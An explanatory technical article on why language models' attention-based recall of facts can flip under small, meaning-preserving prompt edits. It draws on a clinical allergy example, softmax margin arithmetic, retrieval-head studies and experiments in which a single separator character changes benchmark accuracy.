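# Sensitivity of attention-based recall to small input changes in language models

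## What does it mean for a language model to recall a fact through attention?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. It can use facts from its prompt, the text it receives, and facts it absorbed in training. In both cases, a mechanism called attention helps bring the fact into the answer. The answer can depend on details of wording that should not matter. In an invented example, a clinic pastes a patient's forty-page record into a prompt, and one line on page twelve reads "Allergies: penicillin (rash, 2009)". A nurse adds the question "Which drugs is this patient allergic to?" and gets "penicillin". A colleague with the same record asks "What drug allergies does this patient have?" and gets the reply that there are none in the record. The record and the meaning of the question are the same, but the answer changes from right to wrong. We call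 such a change, in either direction, a flip.

### From text to attention weights

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or stretches of blank space. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers (48 in the largest GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI). Each layer adds to every token's vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those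 tokens becomes the next piece of the answer.

Many attention heads share the attention step and run in parallel. From each token's current vector a head computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the position where the model is about to write with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design, called the transformer, that nearly all current language models descend from. For a single query q, their calculation comes to this:

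weightⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σⱼ weightⱼ vⱼ

Here kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, the dot product q · kⱼ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and d is the number of entries in each. The attention score of token j is q · kⱼ / √d. The softmax converts the scores of all the tokens into positive attention weights that sum to 1, so it determines how much a small change in a score affects the weights. The head then mixes the value vectors in proportion to these weights. If "penicillin" has a weight of 0.6 when the model is about to answer, its value vector makes up six tenths of the mixture. At a weight of 0.05, other tokens supply nearly all of it. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of two vectors with d independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance d, so longer vectors would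 otherwise give more extreme scores.

The feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, using two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function in between. They seem to store much of what a model learned in training. Position encoding supplies word order, which attention alone does not capture. The original transformer added a different pattern of sines and cosines to the vector at each position, so that a token's key reflected its position as well as its identity. An extra blank line near the top of a prompt shifts the position of everything after it.

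In a model that writes text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and attention is the only way information moves between positions. The allergy on page twelve can therefore reach the answer only through attention. This may take more than one step, where one head moves the information to a position in between and a head in a later layer moves it from there to the answer.

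### Context recall and stored recall

Context recall is using a fact from the prompt, while stored recall is producing a fact learned in training. Stored facts are held in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which are different from attention weights. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) gives "What is the capital of the United States?" as a question for stored recall, since a model needs nothing beyond the question. The allergy question calls for context recall. Often either kind of recall could supply an answer. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) use a passage that falsely states that Mike Tyson was a New York firefighter from 1980 to 1984, then ask what he has worked as. The answer is "firefighter" by context recall and "boxer" by stored recall.

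To find out which heads retrieve facts from a passage and which retrieve what the model learned in training, Kahardipraja and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to the answer in two cases: when a passage contradicted what the model had learned, and when there was no passage. They selected the 100 heads whose contributions were most skewed toward the first case and the 100 most skewed toward the second, then switched heads off (ablation). In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads, removing 20 heads from the relevant group cut the score for right answers by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and setting. Removing random heads barely changed the score. In another experiment, they inserted the title of a famous poem into a biography and raised the attention weights that 40 copying heads gave to the title's tokens. Llama then produced the title with a score of 93 out of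 100, compared with 16 when they did the same with random heads. A high weight on the right token can therefore be enough to make the model produce it, at least when experimenters force that weight in dozens of heads at once.

In stored recall, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, but attention still helps retrieve it. Geva and colleagues traced how GPT-2 and a somewhat larger model, GPT-J, process prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple". Early feed-forward layers add many attributes associated with the company to the vector at the last token of the subject ("Music"). Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then combine the two and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

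The evidence for this path comes from blocking parts of it. When researchers cancelled early feed-forward updates in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words among the top words read from the subject's vector fell by about 88%. Cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Extraction also does more than copy the subject's top-ranked attribute, since the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector but first in the attention step's output where extraction happened.

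Heads that do this are called answer-extraction heads. Some papers also call them retrieval heads, which can cause confusion with the heads that copy from the prompt. The account doesn't cover every case. It is based on about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model had answered correctly, and in GPT-2 the attention step visibly produced the answer in 68% of them.

Some heads involved in stored recall attend little to the subject. *Summing Up the Facts*, a 2024 paper on additive mechanisms in factual recall, describes relation heads, which attend to words like "is owned by" and promote many answers of the right type, regardless of which company is named. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) lists them alongside mover heads, which attend to the subject, and mixture heads, which attend to both. Rewording the question replaces the tokens that relation heads attend to. An edit can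 therefore disturb stored recall through relation heads, or through lexical task heads (whose output, decoded into words, names the task being asked), even though the fact is not in the text.

The two kinds of recall rely on some of the same attention heads. When Kahardipraja and colleagues removed the heads that favour the passage, answers got worse even without a passage, probably because some of those heads process the question. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, chose heads more narrowly, by how strongly each one pushes the model toward the answer from the fact's position in the prompt. Neutralising 50 such heads in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B destroyed context recall on their test. Stored recall, tested with questions such as which country Paris belongs to, stayed at its usual level. The two results are consistent if heads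 that process the question serve both kinds of recall while heads that fetch from the prompt serve only context recall.

### Retrieval heads and the needle test

The term "retrieval head" comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which bases its definition on the needle-in-a-haystack test that Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The experimenter inserts a short statement, the needle, somewhere in a long unrelated text, the haystack, and asks a question that only the needle answers. In one of their needles, the top recommendation for San Francisco was eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. Wu and colleagues checked that the model could not answer from stored knowledge, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt.

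While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the token with the head's highest attention weight lies in the needle and is also the token that the model is generating. In the allergy record, this would be a head whose largest weight falls on "penicillin" just as the model writes "penicillin". The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies in this way:

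retrieval score of head h = |gₕ ∩ k| / |k|

where k stands for the tokens of the needle and gₕ for the tokens that the head copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 trials per model, with three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten depths of insertion. A head with an average of 0.1 or more passed as a retrieval head.

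Only about 3% to 6% of heads in each model did this, while 45% to 73% scored zero. Masking the top 50 heads brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. In some failures, the top heads missed part of the needle or attended to the wrong passage. When the model made up an answer, they had mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which often absorbs attention without contributing much.

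The cut-off of 0.1 is a convention. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept it for Llama-3.1 but lowered it to 0.05 for two other model families after pilot runs. Averaging also hides how much the set of active heads changes from token to token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the two conditions at each token and found that about 13 heads of Llama-3.1-8B met them at a typical step, but 238 met them at least once. The active sets at consecutive tokens had an average overlap of 0.28, where 1 means identical sets. Masking the heads active at each step impaired retrieval far more than masking the same number from a fixed list. Some of that gap is due to the design of the comparison, since the experimenters picked the active heads after seeing them attend to the right token.

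A more serious gap in the definition is that it misses answers that do not appear word for word in the text. If the nurse asks whether the patient can take amoxicillin, the answer is no, because amoxicillin is a penicillin, but the word "no" does not appear in the allergy line. A head could be entirely responsible for the correct answer and still score zero. Gema and colleagues therefore separate where a head reads, which its attention weights show, from what it writes, which depends on how it transforms the values it reads. On questions with non-literal answers, removing the 50 heads ranked highest by their method lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.40 to zero, while removing the 50 ranked highest by the original retrieval score lowered it to 0.29. Other detectors also select different heads from the original. The one in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*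 (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shares only 8 of its top 32 heads with the original in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Edits that should not matter

A meaning-preserving edit changes wording, punctuation, spacing or layout and should leave the correct answer as it was. Applied to the allergy prompt, the usual kinds look like this (the examples are again invented):

| Kind of edit | Example | How it could change the meaning after all |
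|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "drug" becomes "medication" | "Drug" can include recreational drugs |
| Paraphrase | "What drug allergies does this patient have?" becomes "Which drugs must this patient avoid because of an allergy?" | The new question may take in related drugs, such as amoxicillin |
| Punctuation | "Allergies: penicillin" becomes "Allergies - penicillin" | In clinical notes a minus sign can mean "absent" |
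| Separator | A vertical bar replaces the semicolon between entries | The bar may already have a use inside an entry |
| Spacing | Two spaces instead of one | Columns may rely on alignment |
| Layout | A list becomes running text | An entry may lose the heading that explained it |
| Irrelevant added text | A note about parking at the clinic | The note may mention another patient |

No formal test settles whether two prompts in ordinary language mean the same thing, so someone has to read both and decide. Sensible readers will disagree about paraphrases more than about a doubled space. The decision matters because if an edit changes the question, a different answer may be correct. The decision is based on how people read, but nearly every one of these edits gives the model a different sequence of tokens, including edits a person would not notice.

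The location of the edit also matters. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so rewording a question that follows the record doesn't change the record's keys and values. It changes the question's tokens and the queries computed from that point on. An edit inside the record can also change the keys and values of everything after it.

### Telling an edit's effect from chance

Chat services commonly draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of answering the allergy question correctly under either wording, so the rewording has no effect. Asking once with each wording will still give one right and one wrong answer in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. The nurse and the colleague got only one answer each, so they have not shown that the wording mattered. They would have to ask each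 version many times and compare how often the model was right.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, avoids the randomness of sampling, and Wu and colleagues used it by default. However, it can turn a small change in probability into a different answer. If an edit lowers the probability of "penicillin" from 0.51 to 0.49 and a single other token holds the rest, the answer switches to that token.

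## Why can a small edit move attention a long way?

A small edit can move attention a long way because the softmax, which turns scores into weights, is most sensitive when a head splits its attention about evenly between the fact's token and its competitors. A modest change in score then moves a large part of the head's attention, whereas the same change moves almost none if one side is far ahead.

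### From the edit to the attention score

An edit can change an attention score only through the query or the key, most directly by changing the tokens. Swapping "drug" for "medication" replaces one token's vector with another. A typing error can change the input more, because a misspelt word often splits into several fragments that rarely appeared together in training.

The effect of a shift in position depends on how the model encodes position. Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. A blank line above the whole record therefore leaves the distance from the question to the allergy line unchanged, while a blank line between them increases it slightly. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language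 Models* (2026) predicts from theory an effect it calls position aliasing, in which two positions far apart may contribute almost the same amount to a head's score, so that position no longer helps the head separate the fact from a competitor.

Suppose an edit changes the query from q to q + a and the fact's key from k to k + b. The fact's score then changes by

(a · k + q · b + a · b) / √d

If only the question changes, b is zero. The weight, however, depends on the score margin, which is the fact's score minus that of its competitors. Against a competitor with key k′, rewording the question changes the margin by a · (k − k′) / √d. Any part of the query's change that raises both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged. When the competitor resembles the fact, such as another drug in the same record, k − k′ is short, so the rewording can move the margin less, but the margin was already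 small.

These formulas describe a single head. After the first layer, queries and keys come from vectors that earlier layers have already modified, so the edit's effect can grow or shrink before it reaches a later head. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, which preserves much of what was there. But an earlier head near its own tipping point may produce a quite different output after the edit, which changes the input to every later head. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in many transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the entries are nearly equal, that division magnifies the small differences between them.

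### From the score margin to the answer

Take one head, one token that holds the fact, and n competing tokens. Suppose the fact's token has score s and every competitor has score s − Δ, so that Δ is the margin. The softmax gives the fact the weight

p = eˢ / (eˢ + n · eˢ⁻ᐞ) = 1 / (1 + n · e^(−Δ)), where ᐞ stands for Δ

The score s cancels, so only the margin Δ and the number of competitors n affect the weight p. The odds p / (1 − p) equal e^Δ / n. Reducing the margin by 1 always divides those odds by e, about 2.7, but how much the weight changes depends on its starting value. The slope of p with respect to Δ is p(1 − p), which peaks at one quarter when p is one half. This happens at Δ = ln n, or about 6.9 for 1,000 competitors.

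Suppose the model's answer is either the right token or one rival, and the right token's lead in the final scores is 10p − 4, where p is the attention weight on the fact. With no attention on the fact, the rival leads by 4, and with full attention, the right token leads by 6. A second softmax turns the lead into the right token's probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−lead)).

| Competitors | Margin Δ | Weight p on the fact | Lead 10p − 4 | Chance of a right answer |
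|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 0.99 | 5.9 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.98 | 5.8 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.73 | 3.3 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.27 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 0.21 | −1.9 | 0.13 |

An edit that lowers the margin from 12 to 11 has no visible effect. One that lowers it from 7.9 to 6.9 cuts the chance of a right answer from 0.96 to 0.73, and a further drop to 5.9 cuts it to 0.21. Greedy decoding would still pick the right token at 6.9, so the first drop in accuracy would go unnoticed. The top answer changes when the right token's lead reaches zero, at p = 0.4, or a margin of about 6.5. Close enough to that point, rounding differences between two runs of the same prompt could decide the answer.

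This is a toy model, and the numbers 10 and 4 are invented. In a real language model, the competing tokens have unequal scores, and a fact usually spans several tokens. Dozens of heads may also retrieve the same fact, so the answer may not change if one of them misses it.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, hid a passage containing the answer among others without it, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They measured margins in the attention heads that scored the answer's passage highest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the margin was about 7 to 10 over filler such as "The grass is green", but only 2 to 3 over passages on the right topic that lacked the answer.

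The passages were 100 to 150 tokens long, so a full prompt held roughly 1,000 of them. If each passage counts as one competitor, the toy formula gives the answer's passage a weight between 0.52 and 0.96 when the others are all filler, and below 0.02 when they are all on-topic. These figures are rough because the margins are averages over whole passages. The softmax is exponential, so one high-scoring word can draw far more attention than its passage's average suggests.

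The two margins differed by 5.83 on average, and e^5.83 is about 340, so a token from a misleading passage receives about 340 times as much attention as a token of filler. If a tenth of the competitors are misleading, they receive about 97% of the attention that goes to competitors. Gao and colleagues use this to explain why the first few misleading passages do most of the harm to accuracy. The same reasoning applies to edits. Adding a note about parking at the clinic has almost no effect on the competition, but a single line in that note about another patient's allergy can draw more attention than pages of filler.

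Dividing all scores by a temperature τ below 1 sharpens the softmax and widens a thin margin. In the toy model, τ = 0.9 raises a margin of 7.9 to 8.8 and the weight from 0.73 to 0.87, but it also enlarges every disturbance in the scores by 11%. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* warns that sharper attention can put too much weight on the wrong token. When Gao and colleagues tried τ = 0.9 on Llama, accuracy fell at every proportion of misleading passages. They attribute this to the fact that the model was trained at τ = 1.

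### Why longer prompts need larger margins

The last row of the table has the same margin as the third, but ten times as many competitors, and the weight falls from 0.73 to 0.21. Restoring it would take a margin of 10.2, an increase of ln 10. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a general version. If at least m competitors score within Δ of the fact's token, its weight is at most 1 / (1 + m · e^(−Δ)). They also work out what would guarantee the fact a weight of 1 − ε however the competitors score. The margin over every one of them must be at least

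ln((T − 1)(1 − ε) / ε)

where T is the number of tokens. For a weight of 0.9 that comes to 9.1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 14.0 in one of 128,000. The requirement grows slowly, but nothing in the attention formula makes the margin grow with it.

The worst case assumes that every added token competes. Ten thousand tokens at a margin of 15 would together take less than 1% of the attention, so a long appendix of billing codes might do no harm. Whether length hurts depends on how many of the new tokens resemble the fact. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), the average strength of a competitor stayed nearly constant as the text grew, so the weight follows the same formula with length in place of n. With the target one, two or three positions back, a straight-line fit of the inverse weight against length explained 91% to 94% of the variation in the inverse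 weight.

The effect of an edit also depends on the length of the input. With 1,000 competitors, a margin of 9.2 gives a weight of 0.91, and reducing the margin by 1 lowers the weight by 0.12. With 10,000 competitors, the same margin gives a weight of about 0.5, where the weight is most sensitive to the margin, and the same reduction lowers it by 0.23. A rewording that is harmless in a two-page record could therefore cause a failure in a forty-page one, even though it changes the score by the same amount. Experiments do find lower accuracy on long prompts, though this effect is only one of several reasons.

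### How fast can attention change?

Mathematicians describe the smoothness of a function by its Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, where the double bars measure the length of a vector. A constant of 3 means that the output never moves more than three times as far as the input. Some functions have no such constant. The exponential function gets steeper without limit, so no K is large enough.

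Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant either. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token's vector is a single number. A token with the value zero has a score of zero with every token, so it attends to all of them equally. If its value moves slightly away from zero, the scores spread apart in proportion to the other tokens' values, and attention shifts toward the tokens at one end of the range. The rate of this shift increases with the variance of those values, which can be arbitrarily large, so the rate has no upper limit.

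In practice, normalisation limits this sensitivity by keeping the vectors that enter attention within a fixed size. Attention has a Lipschitz constant for inputs of limited size, but the constant depends on that size. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) studied the local Lipschitz constant, which describes how fast the output can change near one particular input. They proved that, for vectors of limited size, it grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens n. On real text in GPT-2 and BERT, it grew more slowly, at about the fourth root of n, so a sixteenfold increase in length roughly doubled it, while the bound allows a factor of four. They saw square-root growth only with vectors they built for the purpose and fed directly into the attention layer.

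Those bounds ignore how the head distributes its attention, which the toy model suggests is decisive. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include it. If x₁ is the largest attention weight and x₂ the second largest, the softmax at that point changes at a rate of at most

x₁ · (1 − x₁ + x₂)

This is largest, at one half, when two tokens each hold half the attention. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the attention or when attention spreads thinly over very many tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole record is very stable in this sense, but it is no use for finding the allergy. On images processed by a vision transformer, their estimate was within 3.5% of the true value on average, compared with 85% for the next best estimate. They did not test it on text.

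A Lipschitz constant describes the worst input and the worst direction of change, so these bounds don't predict the effect of an ordinary edit, which may be much smaller. The gap between the bound and the actual effect widens when layers are stacked, because their constants multiply. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that when a layer adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do, its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of what it adds. With 32 such steps, an added constant of 0.1 gives an overall bound of about 21, and an added constant of 1 gives more than four billion. The second bound is far above the amplification anyone would expect from an extra comma, because it assumes that each layer amplifies the difference in the worst possible direction and that all these directions line up.

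These definitions also fit text edits poorly, because they compare two inputs of the same length that lie close together. Replacing a word swaps one vector for another that may be far away, and adding a line changes the number of vectors.

The same tools are useful for studying whether a model that reasons step by step before answering can recover from an edit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat each reasoning step as a function of the previous step's state and the prompt, with Lipschitz constants γ for the state and C for the prompt. If γ is below 1, each step shrinks the difference left by the previous one. But the model also rereads the edited prompt at every step, which adds a new difference. As the number of steps grows, the bound on the final difference approaches C / (1 − γ) times the size of the edit and never reaches zero.

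Wang and colleagues also conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect of an edit, and they report that experiments on four models agree. Their bound doesn't support this, because it rises toward its limit as steps are added. It would fall only if the first step's difference, relative to the edit, exceeded C / (1 − γ), and under their definitions it cannot exceed C. The claim therefore depends on the experiments. Longer reasoning is also limited because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, a reasoning token can pass on no more of the fact than its own attention weight on the fact allows. If the model missed the allergy line when it read the record, writing more text helps only if one of the new tokens attends to that line.

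### A bias toward insensitive functions

Other theoretical work suggests that transformers should be rather insensitive to small edits. It concerns functions that map a string of bits to yes or no. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings. Parity, which is yes when the number of ones is even, has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the output. A function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

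*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports experiments in which transformers with random weights mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity. This tendency was weaker in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation. It proves that when a transformer computes a function whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input's length, tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its outputs on long inputs. Such solutions are isolated points among the possible weight settings, so they are hard to find through training. This matches the long-standing difficulty of teaching transformers parity.

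Hahn and Rofin's proof also shows that the worst case can be far from the typical one. Earlier bounds on sensitivity contained a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's query and key matrices. They showed that a factor of log n can replace it for all but at most H / n² of inputs, where H is the number of heads and n is the number of bits. With 32 heads and 1,000 bits, the exceptions are at most 32 strings in a million. That share is for random strings of bits, so it may not hold for a clinic's records, which are not random.

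*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a newer proof for transformers with random initial weights. For long enough inputs, practically all of these transformers have some input strings for which the output stays the same whichever single bit is flipped. The paper argues that this carries over to trained models, and predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn the first-bit function. This seems to conflict with experiments cited by Hahn and Rofin, in which transformers learned such functions well. However, the theorem applies to sufficiently long inputs, which may be longer than those in the experiments.

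Low sensitivity also seems to correlate with robustness. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues that found this for functions beyond yes-or-no ones.

Flips are still possible, because a function can be insensitive on average and very sensitive at particular inputs. In a majority vote with 101 voters, where every combination of votes is equally likely, about 8 voters on average could each change the result alone. No single voter could change a 60 to 41 result, but any of the 51 voters in the majority could change a 51 to 50 result. An attention head behaves in much the same way. For most edits to most prompts, it stays far from the tipping point, but for a few it is already close.

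General insensitivity to small edits wouldn't be desirable either. If the question changes from "allergies" to "prescriptions", the answer should change completely, even though only one word is different. The model has to respond to that edit but ignore a change from "drug" to "medication", and a bias toward low sensitivity doesn't distinguish between the two edits.

### Following an edit through the layers

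Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply this kind of mathematics directly to prompts with the same meaning. They treat the model from some layer onward as a function that takes a hidden vector h and returns the log probability of the right next token. Two versions of a prompt give two vectors, h₀ and h₁, with difference Δh. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the function near h₀ by a straight line:

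change in log probability ≈ g · Δh

where g is the gradient, which describes how the log probability responds to a small change in each entry of h₀. The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the change is at most about ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖. If that product were close to zero, both versions would get nearly the same answer probability.

Liu and Chu found that in Llama-3.2-3B, on a set of school science questions, the gradient became smaller in later layers, but the distance ‖Δh‖ between prompts with the same meaning rose from almost zero to about 70. The product of the two rose overall. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move prompts with the same meaning apart instead of grouping them.

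The contrast between the two models is weaker than it looks. The image classifier's vectors were scaled to length 1 before distances were measured, so no distance could exceed 2. The language model's distance of 70 means that its vectors were not scaled this way. Hidden vectors tend to get longer as layers add to them, which can by itself increase the distance between two vectors, even if the angle between them shrinks.

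A large upper bound also does not imply a large effect. Suppose the gradient has length 0.05 and Δh has length 70. The log probability could then change by up to 3.5, enough to multiply or divide the probability by 33. But the change reaches that bound only if the two vectors point in the same or opposite directions. Two random directions in a 3,000-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, which would give a change of around 0.06. Liu and Chu note that the straight-line approximation may introduce errors, and 70 is a long distance over which to apply it.

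The more practical part of the study compares kinds of edit. They applied seven to 11 models from four families, the largest with 4 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each dataset:

| Edit | What changes |
|---|---|
| Early synonym | One token in the first half of the prompt template |
| Late synonym | One token in the second half of the template |
| Slight misalignment | A few tokens, so that the two versions no longer line up exactly |
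| Strong misalignment | The order of the tokens in the template |
| Typing errors | Letters inserted, dropped, swapped or replaced in one to three words |
| Surface formatting | One to three changes to spaces, capitals or punctuation |
| Paraphrase | One to three words, replaced by another language model |

Misalignment moved the hidden vectors further than replacing a token with a synonym did, and strong misalignment moved them further than slight misalignment. When Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B was given open-ended instructions, typing errors had the largest effect, followed by formatting and then paraphrase. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenisation, because a typing error breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces, while a paraphrase of a few words leaves most tokens unchanged. How large an edit is for the model therefore has little to do with how noticeable it is to a reader. The edit's position also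 mattered, but not consistently. In the Qwen and Llama families, small models were more sensitive to late synonyms, and the largest Qwen model was more sensitive to early ones. The older GPT-2 and Pythia families showed no such pattern.

The ranking measures how far each edit moved a vector, not how often the answer flipped or whether attention moved. Reordering tokens can also change emphasis or meaning, which might account for some of the effect. Within each model family, the models with larger average bounds also scored worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. This is some evidence that the distances matter for answers, but it is weak because each family has only two or three models.

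Liu and Chu also forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity. This confirms that the difference between the vectors carries the edit's effect, though some reduction was inevitable because removing the difference removes what later layers would otherwise respond to. The experiment doesn't show which heads produced the difference or whether a shift in their attention caused it.

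## When is a fact in the prompt used, and when is it ignored?

Language models use a fact in the prompt most reliably when the question repeats some of the fact's words, the prompt is short, and nothing else in the prompt resembles the fact. Layout also matters. On a simple lookup task, Llama-3.1-8B scored from 0% to 95% depending on which single character separated the examples in its prompt.

### One character between examples

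Many prompts include a few worked examples before the real question to show the model the task and the answer format. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character that separates these examples. The 30 separators tested were the newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, such as the comma, the hash and the vertical bar. One of the main tests was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on subjects from history to mathematics.

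The accuracy gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma answered 60% of the questions correctly with an exclamation mark between the examples but only 31% with a question mark (guessing would give 25%). A larger model did not clearly help. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a slightly smaller gap than the 8-billion one on MMLU (16.1 points) and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (2.6 against 5.8), but a larger gap on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (40.0 against 29.1).

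GPT-4o had an MMLU spread of 45.6 points, but that figure isn't comparable with the others. Su and colleagues scored the open models using answer probabilities, which OpenAI's interface did not provide. They instead had GPT-4o write out an answer and used a text pattern to find the letter in it. The pattern could miss a correct answer if a separator led GPT-4o to phrase it unusually.

A spread also depends on only two of the 30 results. GPT-4o scored 33% with the question mark and 49% with the colon, but between 61% and 79% with the other 28. Gemma scored 65% on CommonsenseQA with the question mark and between 79% and 81% with everything else, so one bad separator accounts for nearly the whole spread. Qwen's MMLU scores, on the other hand, ranged fairly evenly from 40% to 65%. (The published spread of 23.5 leaves out the lowest of them, 40.05% for the dollar sign.)

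Su and colleagues also conclude that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. Their full MMLU results for the three smaller models support this only if different models get different separators. When all three get the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30, Gemma leads with the other five, and Llama never leads.

Two tasks come closer to testing context recall than MMLU, where the examples in the prompt don't contain the answer to the final question. In one, the model had to sort bank customers' messages into categories with meaningless labels such as "class_00", which it could learn only from the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples. In the other, the lookup task, the prompt paired keys with values and the model had to return the value for a given key. Llama's accuracy on this task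 ranged from 0% to 95%.

To explain the difference, Su and colleagues compared the newline with the space on the lookup task. They report that the "attention score" of the right key was 25% higher with the newline, and conclude that a good separator steers attention to the right place. But they computed this number by feature ablation, which removes a piece of the input and records how much the output changes, so it is neither an attention weight nor a score before the softmax. A high value means that the output depends on that piece, by whatever route inside the model. Since a model that looks up the right value must depend on the right key, the result may largely restate the difference in accuracy. Recording the attention weights of the retrieval heads under both separators would test the conclusion more directly.

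### Can a model learn to ignore the separator?

The simplest remedy they tried was to name the separator in a line at the top of the prompt, such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by #". This raised the average score in all nine comparisons. It was less successful at making the choice of separator unimportant, as the spreads in their full results show. All figures are in percentage points:

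| Model | Test | Average, not named | Average, named | Spread, not named | Spread, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 44.2 | 49.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 49.7 | 63.9 | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 81.7 | 83.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 48.1 | 51.5 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
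| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | CommonsenseQA | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ARC-Challenge | 68.7 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The spread narrowed in five cases and widened in four. Part of the large gains on CommonsenseQA may also come from telling the model what kind of questions to expect. Su and colleagues' instructions replaced an existing introductory line in the MMLU prompts, but added one to the CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge prompts, which seem to have had none.

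Their other remedy was fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on a public set of instructions, replacing the usual newline with random separators, and found no consistent improvement. But the test could hardly have shown a benefit, because after the same training without random separators, the model's MMLU scores varied by only 1.2 points across all 30 separators. With random separators the range was 2.2 points. Su and colleagues suspect that the training failed because the data contained no worked examples to separate.

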